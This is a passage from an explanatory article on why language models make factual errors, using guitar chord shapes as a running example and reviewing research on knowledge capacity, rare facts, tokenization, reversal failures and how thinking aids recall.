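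Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in its training text. During the plateau, it had sensibly predicted their details from the general statistics. But as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in that text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the others. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its probabilities were some warning of error, even though the wording of the sentences was the same.

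In the first few hundred steps of later training on new people, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original population and learned very little about the newcomers. Mixing the old biographies back in helped only partly. If large models behave the same way, a developer can't easily repair gaps in a model's knowledge by training it on the missing facts.

Real text also mentions some facts far more often than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, explains that a fact's average effect on the model's weights during training is proportional to how often it appears. Grammar constantly shifts the weights in much the same direction, while a rare fact shifts them only occasionally, and later adjustments for common patterns can undo its effect. The model may then do better, on average, by predicting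 something generic. In the survey's example, a model describes a person born in 18th-century France as a peasant, which is statistically likely but doesn't help anyone asking about a particular person.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating training as text compression. A rule of syntax helps compress every sentence, so a model with limited capacity should learn it first, then common facts, then rarer ones. The paper's experiments also used made-up biographies, with some people appearing far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, while larger models also learned rarer ones. Each size of model had a frequency threshold below which it failed to learn a fact, however long it trained. So a fact can appear many times in the training text and still be too rare for a small model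 to learn.

### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can store, in bits. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and six details about an invented person came to about 47.6 bits. When every fact appeared 1,000 times during training, in varied wording, models could store about 2 bits per parameter (weight). At that rate, 100 million parameters would hold the details of roughly four million people. This capacity hardly depended on the shape of the network.

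With only 100 appearances per fact, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. It fell further when the training data included junk text. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. With 1,000 appearances per fact, the same proportion of junk reduced storage much less. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, similar to the name of a trustworthy website, also helped, reducing the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

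The largest models in these tests had about half a billion parameters, so figures for larger models are extrapolations. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

By this measure, a chord dictionary would take up almost no room. A guitar string can be silent, open or pressed at one of, say, twelve frets. Those fourteen options take 3.8 bits to store, so a six-string shape needs at most 23 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 10,000 shapes would fit into about 115,000 parameters, while even the smaller model in PianoBench, Qwen 3.5 9B, has about nine billion. Lack of space can hardly explain why a model gets C major wrong. The shape probably appears too rarely, or amid too much contradictory text, for the model to learn it well. The model may also have stored the shape but failed to retrieve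 it.

Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that a model's average success at predicting words is a poor measure of its knowledge. One of the biographies they used says that a woman "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at a university. A model could predict nearly all the words in that sentence and still get the university wrong. Similarly, if a guitar lesson has 200 tokens and six of them are the frets, a model that gets every fret wrong can still predict 97% of the tokens.

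Language models are still limited in how many facts they can store, even though their other skills have improved a great deal. In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, posted a set of 1,400 factual questions, and he later revised the results. The questions range from famous facts to very obscure ones, such as the founding year of a small museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) leaves out any question that a model could answer by applying a rule, which would rule out questions about how a chord is spelled.

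Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Release date made hardly any difference. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of equal size rose by only 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so the true figure may well be zero.

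Reasoning skills improved much faster than factual recall. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, scores for models of the same size rose about 2 points per month. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they rose 0.03 points per month, though Li had scores for only ten models.

The first version of this work had serious faults. Two readers, posting as Sturb and LawrenceC, repeated the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the scoring code did not do what the paper described. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. After their corrections, Li's widely shared estimate of GPT-5.5's size fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they didn't trust the new number either. Li agreed with much of this and said an AI agent had helped produce the whole project in about four days.

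The finding about release dates held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made. However, the revised scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and some newer models decline to answer far more often than their predecessors. This could hide a modest gain in knowledge, though probably not one as large as the gain in reasoning.

If Li's result is right, newer models should improve faster at chord problems they can work out than at riffs they must remember, unless the models are also larger or can look things up. The near-perfect chord spellings of mid-2026 fit this, but there are no comparable scores for riffs.

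Li also found that models don't know every fact about a famous subject equally well. For obscure places and institutions, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name, but few give the year it opened. On such questions, where any year from the right period looks reasonable, between 37% and 47% of the answers were confidently wrong, compared with less than 1% for capitals.

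The same could be true of songs. Many reviews and interviews mention Metallica's "Blackened", but only tabs and lessons include its fret numbers. That would explain why the chatbot in Geronsin's video named the bands correctly but got the notes wrong.

### Many good sentences, few good shapes

Even if a model learned words and frets equally well, its mistakes would be more noticeable in the frets. A guitar lesson can begin with "Put your ring finger on the A string" or "Start with the A string", and the student can follow either. The software that picks tokens sometimes picks one other than the most probable. This usually does no harm to a sentence, but if the software picks a 2 instead of the 3 in x32010, the chord is wrong.

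With fourteen possibilities on each of six strings, there are about 7.5 million rows, and at most 8,000 of them, or about one in a thousand, contain only the notes of a C major chord (C, E and G). Many of those 8,000 are useless because the frets are too far apart for the hand or a note of the chord is missing. For example, x32988 contains only the right notes, but nobody can stretch from the second fret to the ninth.

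Moving any finger in a major chord shape by even one fret always produces a note outside the chord, because the chord's notes are at least three semitones apart.

Small error rates also compound. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each string right, and a mistake on one string doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so more than a quarter of the shapes would be wrong. Longer sequences leave more room for mistakes. Under the same assumption, even with a 99% chance of getting each note right, a 50-note riff would be free of mistakes only about 60% of the time.

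These figures are calculated, not measured, and real errors are unlikely to be independent because the model predicts each fret partly from the ones it has already written. A model that confuses C major with another chord may get several strings wrong together, which would leave more shapes entirely correct than the calculation suggests. Under the same simple assumption, GPT-4's score of 47.5% in 2023 would correspond to about 88% for each string. A paragraph could still read very well if 88% of its words were the best possible choice.

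## Is a chord shape remembered or worked out?

Unlike a stranger's birthday, a chord shape can be worked out, because the tuning and the notes of the chord determine which frets are possible. A chatbot can therefore either recall a shape or calculate it, and a wrong shape may come from faulty recall or a mistake in the calculation. In 2023, GPT-4 seems to have relied mostly on memory. The thinking models of 2026 do well enough on related tasks that they can probably calculate a shape, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether they do.

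### Deriving F♯m7♭5

The chord F♯m7♭5 is common in jazz but rare in beginners' songbooks. Its notes can be worked out from its name. The "m7" stands for a minor seventh chord, which consists of the root and the notes 3, 7 and 10 semitones above it. With F♯ as the root, those are F♯, A, C♯ and E. The "♭5" lowers the fifth, the note seven semitones above the root, by one semitone. This changes C♯ to C, so the chord is F♯, A, C and E.

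The next step is to find these notes on the guitar. In standard tuning, they occur at the following places on the open strings and first four frets. The shape 2x221x is one common choice from these places.

| String | Places for a note of the chord | Choice in 2x221x | Note that sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th (lowest) | E (open), F♯ (fret 2) | 2 | F♯ |
| 5th | A (open), C (fret 3) | x | none |
| 4th | E (fret 2), F♯ (fret 4) | 2 | E |
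| 3rd | A (fret 2) | 2 | A |
| 2nd | C (fret 1) | 1 | C |
| 1st (highest) | E (open), F♯ (fret 2) | x | none |

A model that calculates the shape has to do five things:

1. Spell the chord.
2. Locate its notes on each string.
3. Choose one note, or silence, for each string, so that every note of the chord sounds somewhere.
4. Check that a hand can reach all the frets.
5. Print the six characters in order, from the lowest string to the highest.

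If the model overlooks the "♭5" in the first step, it can do every other step correctly and still print 2x222x, which has a C♯ in place of the C. That is a standard shape for F♯m7, the plain minor seventh chord, so it is easy to play and sounds fine. A model that spelled F♯m7♭5 correctly but counted one fret too far on the B string would print the same shape. Other slips are just as hard to spot. For example, 2x121x is an F♯ diminished seventh chord, and 2x231x is F♯7♭5.

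The calculation also leaves many shapes to choose from. Within the first four frets, 60 shapes contain only the notes F♯, A, C and E, with all four present, and 26 of those have F♯ at the bottom. Some are no use to a guitarist. *A Machine Learning Approach for MIDI to Guitar Tablature Conversion* (Kaliakatsos-Papakostas, Bastas and colleagues, 2022) counts a shape as playable if it has at most one note per string and all its fretted notes lie within six frets of one another. All 60 shapes pass, including 232212, which requires pressing down all six strings across three different frets and is close to impossible with four fingers.

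The best models now have little trouble with spelling. GPT 5.6 Sol made no mistakes on the twelve-question test in *Testing LLMs on undergraduate music theory*. The paper reports that its tedious questions, chosen to overload the models' thinking, did so for the models of 2025 but not for current ones. The closest test of the second step, finding the fret for a note, is FretBench, which tests the reverse by giving the fret and asking for the note. The leading models made few mistakes on it.

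### Remembering the shapes

A model could also memorize the shapes instead of calculating them, and it would have ample room to do so. With six options per string, there are 46,656 possible shapes within the first four frets, so each takes about 15.5 bits to store. Since a parameter holds about 2 bits, even 5,000 shapes would need only roughly 39,000 parameters.

A more likely problem is that many shapes are rare in the training text. In the two collections of guitar files that D'Hooge and colleagues examined, more than half of the chords had A, G, D, C or E as their root, a moderate imbalance given that those five would make up 42% if all twelve roots were equally common. Chord types are much less evenly spread. Major chords are the most common, followed by minor chords and power chords, then a long tail of sevenths and other complex chords. F♯m7♭5 has a less common root and is an uncommon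 type, so its shapes presumably appear in the training text far less often than x32010.

How common a chord is only roughly explains GPT-4's results in the 2023 test by Wu and colleagues. GPT-4 got ten of the twelve minor sevenths right but only eight of the twelve major chords, even though major chords are the most common kind. With so few chords of each kind, the difference could be luck. GPT-4's poor scores on retuned guitars are better evidence that it remembered the shapes, because a model that worked them out from the tuning would only have had to start counting from a different note.

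A model can also combine memory and calculation. The shape 2x221x has no open strings, so a player can slide it up one fret to 3x332x, which is Gm7♭5. A model that remembered the shape for one root could work out each of the other eleven by adding the same number to all four frets. D'Hooge and colleagues used this method when they trained a small neural network to suggest shapes. Many chords were rare in their files, so they moved the shapes up and down the neck and renamed the chords to match, which more than tripled the training data. The method doesn't work directly with x32010, because its open strings keep the same pitch when the hand moves.

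### Where to play the right notes

Working out the notes doesn't settle where to play them. An A at the fifth fret of the lowest string, for example, has the same pitch as the open A string, and guitarists have habits and preferences about which to use. Several specialised programs are built only to make this choice, and their results show how much of it the notes don't determine.

A program can learn which notes belong to a chord without reliably learning which shapes a hand can play. Given only a chord's name, the network of D'Hooge and colleagues mostly suggested the right notes, scoring 0.87 or 0.88 out of 1, depending on the collection. It scored only about 0.45 for matching the strings and frets that the transcriber had chosen. A version that also received the preceding chord's shape scored between 0.60 and 0.67 for strings and frets, but about 15% of its suggestions were unplayable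 by the researchers' measure, compared with 3% to 4% of the transcribers' own shapes.

*Fretting-Transformer* (Hamberger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as translation. Its model uses the same type of network as a chatbot, but it is tiny and handles only music. It receives the pitches and timings of a piece and produces a string and a fret for each note. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple rule that always chooses the lowest possible fret.

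| Collection | Lowest-fret rule matches the human tab | Fretting-Transformer matches the human tab |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pieces for learners | 98.30% | 98.41% |
| Acoustic guitar tabs from a community site | 79.21% | 81.58% |
| Jazz | 58.11% | 72.19% |

Every note in these results has the right pitch, because a correction step replaced the few wrong ones. For easy pieces, the simple rule is almost as good as the trained model. In jazz, more than a quarter of the notes are in a different place than the human transcriber chose, though this doesn't make them wrong. In an excerpt from "Smoke on the Water", the program used open strings where the transcriber had not, and Hamberger and colleagues think many guitarists would prefer its version.

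A recording gives some clues to the position, since the same note sounds slightly different on different strings, but it doesn't fully determine the position either. *TART* (2026) describes a system that scored 67.0% for placing notes when given only the correct pitches and 71.8% when also given the audio.

An expert guitarist doesn't always use the same shape for the same chord. Vélez Vásquez, Baelemans and colleagues (2025) recorded guitarists playing 97 songs for *FretboardFlow*, using a pickup that captures each string separately, and collected several ways of playing the same chord progressions. The most convenient shape depends on the chords around it, so they built a model that uses both the chords and the earlier hand positions. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a single player had made more than half of the recordings, so the collection may largely reflect that person's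 habits.

Piano fingering is even less predictable from the notes. *Statistical Models for Automatic Fingering-Annotated Piano Sheet Music Transcription* (Penner and Hindle, 2026) tested eight methods of choosing the hand and finger for each note. The best model chose the same hand as the human annotators for 90.8% of the notes, but the same hand and finger for only 56.6%.

None of these programs is a chatbot, so their scores don't measure how well a chatbot would do. But the scores make it doubtful that calculation alone could produce the shape a guitarist expects. A program that calculated perfectly would find all 60 shapes for F♯m7♭5 and would still need some exposure to guitar music to choose 2x221x.

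### Calculating without written steps

To print the 1 in 2x221x, a model has to get from the chord's name to the note C, and from C to the first fret of the B string. If it answers immediately, it must take both steps inside the network while predicting a single token. The network has a fixed number of layers that run one after another, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes questions that need a minimum number of layers. In a model with fewer, the chain of steps breaks off before the answer. The survey also describes Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to use it for the next step.

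*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines questions that require a model to combine two facts without writing anything down. Models did this reliably when the second step was close to their training data, but otherwise failed, even though they had stored both facts correctly. If chords behave the same way, a model could have stored that F♯m7♭5 contains C and where C is on the B string, and still print the wrong fret.

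Thinking removes this limit, because the model writes down each intermediate result and can start the next step from it. *PianoBench* shows how much difference thinking makes to one model, GPT 5.6 Sol. The test has 250 four-option multiple-choice questions about short piano passages. The researchers also asked the questions without the music to find out how many a model could guess from the wording.

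| Amount of thinking | With the notes as text | Without the music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| Medium | 85.6% | 56.0% |
| High | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Extra high | 88.0% | 58.8% |

When the model answered without thinking, having the notes raised its score 18 percentage points above what it could guess. With thinking, the gain was about 30 points, and a medium amount of thinking was enough for nearly all of the benefit. GPT 6 Astra with high thinking scored highest, at 93.2%. Of the 17 questions it missed, four had an incorrect transcript of the music and one had an incorrect answer key.

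Training can have part of the same effect. PianoBench reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, was trained further on YouTube piano lessons, with the teachers' explanations next to the notes they played. After general training in following instructions, it scored 56.0% without thinking, compared with 42.8% for a version trained without the lessons. A version trained on the same explanations and notes in separate documents scored 42.4%, so the lessons helped only when the explanations accompanied the notes. A guitar lesson that explains why a shape contains certain notes may therefore teach a model more than a chord chart alone, although nobody has tried this with chords.

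Results from other music tests differ on how much thinking helps. *Towards an AI Musician* (2025) used 1,600 questions about rhythm, chords, intervals and scales. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, beat DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on, by 18.69% overall. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) found that step-by-step reasoning added very little. Its tasks included identifying the kind of chord, and the models were already close to perfect when given the notes as data, so they had little room to improve. Naming a chord from its notes also takes fewer steps than placing those notes on a guitar.

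### Letters in words

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The mistake resembles a wrong fret, because the rule is simple and the model can usually explain it. Many people blame the way text is split into tokens. If a model receives "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry", its input doesn't contain the separate letters.

Counting letters is still possible when words are split into tokens. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. "Straw" has one and "berry" has two, so "strawberry" has three. A model has a limited vocabulary of tokens, so it could in principle store the letter counts for each one and add them up.

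Tokens seem to matter more for finding a letter than for counting it. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on how often a letter occurs in a word and at which position it first or last appears. The best, GPT-4o, counted correctly 89% of the time but found the right position only about 64% of the time. Its counting errors were almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (a correlation of 0.009, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). They were more closely related to how often the letter actually occurred (−0.34). GPT-4o was somewhat worse at finding a letter inside a long token (about −0.25), but this relation is also weak, so most of the position errors must have had other causes.

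*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) also found that more tokens per item did not make counting harder. Every model did 7 to 24 percentage points better on lists of random strings than on the comparison lists, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. One model tended to answer with even numbers. In one version of the test, when a list had eleven items, 85% of its answers were 12.

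In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to answer immediately whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times. Most did little better than guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". Yet the researchers could train a simple classifier to read the correct count from the models' internal activity. They traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that made the correct answer less likely. Larger versions, with up to nine billion parameters, had the same problem.

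A model counting up a guitar string could fail in the same way, by working out a correct intermediate result that doesn't make it into the answer. This is speculation, because none of these experiments involved music. The models were also either small or fairly old, and they mostly answered without thinking.

### Tabs as grids of characters

Tokens could cause more trouble with a chord's notation than with its theory. If a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, groups up to three digits together, x32010 becomes "x", "320" and "10". The model then has to process "320" as the frets for three separate strings. A space or hyphen between the frets would keep each string's number separate.

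A tab has to line up as well. The eighth-fret C major chord, 8-10-10-9-8-8, looks like this:

```
e|--8---
B|--8---
G|--9---
D|--10--
A|--10--
E|--8---
```

The number 10 takes up two characters, so the lines with single digits need an extra dash. If the model omits it, everything after that point on those lines shifts one place left, and notes meant to be played together no longer line up.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on typed grids, though not on tabs. In some tasks, the models read maps or Gomoku boards (Gomoku is a game in which players try to get five stones in a row). In another, they had to lay out a table with straight columns.

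| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a Sokoban map | 48% | 98% |
| Reading a FrozenLake map | 59% | 99% |
| Gomoku, horizontal and vertical lines | 36% | 97% |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 34% | 94% |
| Aligning a table | 21% | 36% |

GPT-5, a thinking model from 2025, read the grids almost perfectly but was poor at producing aligned ones. Thinking models often write out the characters in their tokens one at a time, which works but uses many tokens. GPT-5 used about 11,600 per Gomoku question, compared with about 470 for GPT-4. Extra thinking helps less reliably with alignment. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 34% to 59% when it thought longer, but DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3. The table task also had strict style rules, so a model that scores 36% on it might still manage a simple tab.

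Splitting a grid into single characters does not always help. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports experiments with grids of letters. When the researchers removed the spaces between letters, the tokenizer joined letters into small groups. Accuracy improved on a task about the grid's quadrants but fell on a word search.

Models can also lose their place when every character has its own token. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings, such as random sequences of the letters a and b. All the models read each a and b as a separate token, but they still made mistakes in many of the strings and often copied longer ones perfectly less than half the time. Strings with more repetition were harder.

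Wen and colleagues think the models partly copy by matching. The model finds an earlier place where the last few characters were the same and copies whatever came next, rather than keeping track of its position. In a riff with the frets 0-3-5-0-3-5-0-3-6, a model that relies on matching may follow the third 0-3 with another 5 instead of the 6. The researchers proved that a network with only two layers can in principle copy by position, so they attribute the problem to what models tend to learn rather than to a limit of the network. They propose giving each token a row number and a column number, and small models with this change copied almost perfectly after training. This seems well suited to tabs, which are repetitive and consist mostly of dashes, but the experiments did not include any. A single six-character shape is probably too short to cause this problem.

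### What researchers have tested on chords

Of these explanations, only reliance on memory and the lack of written steps have been tested directly on chord shapes. Wu and colleagues tested both in a 2023 study. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 only on the retuned guitars, where memory was little use.

Researchers have tested how the choice of tokens affects the accuracy of tabs, but only in a specialised model. Hamberger and colleagues found that the model wrote more accurate tabs when it used one token for the string and fret together instead of two separate tokens. They suggest that making one correct choice is easier than making two. The FretBench developer's suspicion about tokens remains untested in chatbots, and there seem to be no published experiments on how well chatbots align or copy tabs.

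A fairly simple experiment could separate most of these causes in a current model by asking for the same chords in several ways: the note names alone, the place of each note on each string, the full shape with and without spaces between the fret numbers, and the shape in an unusual tuning. A model that can spell F♯m7♭5 and find C on the B string, but still prints 2x222x, has a different problem from one that lists C♯ among the chord's notes.

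## Is the missing fact absent from the model, or stored and not found?

When a chatbot gives a wrong name or date, it may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. Researchers used to attribute most mistakes about rare facts to missing knowledge. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the strongest models have stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested, and that most of their mistakes about these facts are failures of recall. More obscure facts may still be missing.

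### Rare facts in older models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

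Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents probably made the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so gradual that the researchers estimated a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That is more than 600 times the size of the largest open model in Li's tests.

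Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were even less hopeful about increasing model size. They wrote 14,000 questions, called PopQA, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got only 19%.

Both groups treated this as a memorization problem. But a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it, so accuracy alone could not show which was the cause.

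### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two causes by asking models about each fact in several ways. An empty shelf stands for a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key for one that it stored but cannot recall. The team, mostly at Google Research, took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and had a language model write ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to every question, about 4.5 million in all.

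One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Read the start of the Wikipedia article, up to just before Paterson's name, and supply the name |
| Direct | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three others |
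| Reverse | 2 | Name the band that Paterson formed with the three others |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer the direct and reverse questions by picking from four options |

The two encoding questions recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. One asks the model to continue the article, and the other adds a question at the end of the same text. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model answers at least one of them correctly more than half the time. They don't allow thinking, so the model can't easily work out an answer it hasn't stored.

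A fact counts as known only if the model answers each of the four direct and reverse questions correctly more than half the time. The combinations give five profiles. The last two columns show the 27-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models from Google.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
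| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not recall without thinking 26% of the facts, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%.

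These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as encoding a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing only 72%. Those scores are close to Gemini 3 Pro's, even though all types of question were equally hard for this hypothetical model. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. The direct questions also give better evidence of a real gap, because they have the same answers as the encoding questions, yet GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts on the direct questions alone.

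Larger models seem to recall a greater share of the facts they have encoded, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger helps it to encode facts but does not necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma family, the smallest model recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded when it answered without thinking, and the largest recalled 47%. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall.

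In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity affected recall much more than encoding. The model had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the articles and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The older explanation may still have been right about the models of 2022. In the small Gemma models, rare facts were much less likely than popular ones to be encoded.

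### Questions in reverse

A model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When given the parents' names and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. Presumably many more pages mention her in a sentence about Cruise than the other way round.

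GPT-4's training might have discouraged it from giving out information about private individuals, but Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-3 further training on sentences that described an invented person and then named them, such as one stating that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. When the training sentences began with the name, giving the model the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Models could answer in either order when the prompt itself contained the fact.

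Calderon and colleagues found a smaller gap in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact in the reverse order, because the options include the answer. When a model is asked for Paterson's band, one of the options is Love and Money, and the model can choose it by going from the band's name to Paterson, which is the order in the Wikipedia article.

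In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that let models answer in both directions. Their measurements suggest that the models stored each direction separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models did almost equally well in both directions when the training text presented facts in both orders. A model that fails a reverse question may therefore have stored the fact in only one direction, so part of the apparent recall failure may be missing knowledge.

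### How thinking helps with recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps these models recall what they have stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. Thinking shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5.

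The Gemma models were not trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step instead. This made the three largest of the four models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to be right consistently.

In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps with a question such as who the tenth king of Nepal was.

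The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler, although the filler contained no information. Printing the phrase once helped less, so the model must have benefited from the extra processing that comes with more tokens. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

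Thinking also brings up related facts that lead to the answer. Without thinking, the model named the wrong man as Nepal's tenth king. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra, the correct answer. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model its own list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

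The related facts can be false, because the model produces them from memory too. When all the checked facts in the thinking were true, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to more errors of both kinds, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

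Models don't always make full use of thinking for factual questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that four thinking models did better on trivia when told to think step by step, although they need no such instruction in mathematics. Further training can also improve their recall.

### When the right answer loses to another

Researchers outside OpenAI and Google can't examine the internals of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro when recall fails, but they can examine those of small open models. After its last layer, a model gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for cases in which the right answer appeared in the middle layers but another token scored highest at the end.

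The researchers asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions from PopQA and considered only the first token of each answer. They called the right token readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type. For a question about a birthplace, the other answers would be other cities.

Methods for reading a model's layers found the right token in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model and the method. Some of these cases must be chance, because a method trained on random labels still found it in 10% to 15%. All three proper methods agreed on only 10% to 16%. The answer was therefore visible inside the model in a minority of its mistakes, but the size of that minority is uncertain.

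Whether the right token wins depends on its margin over the competition:

```
margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest competitor
```

If the margin between the right token and its competitor is negative, the model chooses the competitor. Ruscio and Thompson divide this margin into a baseline, which reflects the model's average preferences across all the questions, and a question-specific part. In Llama 3.1 8B's failures, the baseline favoured the competitor by an average of 1.24. If the question-specific part favoured the right token by 0.9, for example, the margin would be −0.34, and the model would answer wrongly despite having some evidence for the right token.

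Token frequency can't be the main cause of the errors, although the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures and common tokens tended to have higher baseline scores. When the researchers removed the part of the model's final state associated with frequency, the right token won in only 2% to 5% of the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson had much more success with another edit, which raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The right token then won in 83% to 92% of the failures. This isn't a practical remedy, because someone has to know the right answer to make the edit. It also doesn't show that the model was close to the right answer beforehand. Among failures with similar margins, the edit worked less often when the right token had been readable.

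Even after this repair, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The edit applied only to the first token of the answer, and the model predicted the rest as usual. If the answer is Bobby Paterson, the first token might be "Bobby", and the model could easily continue with the surname of a different Bobby.

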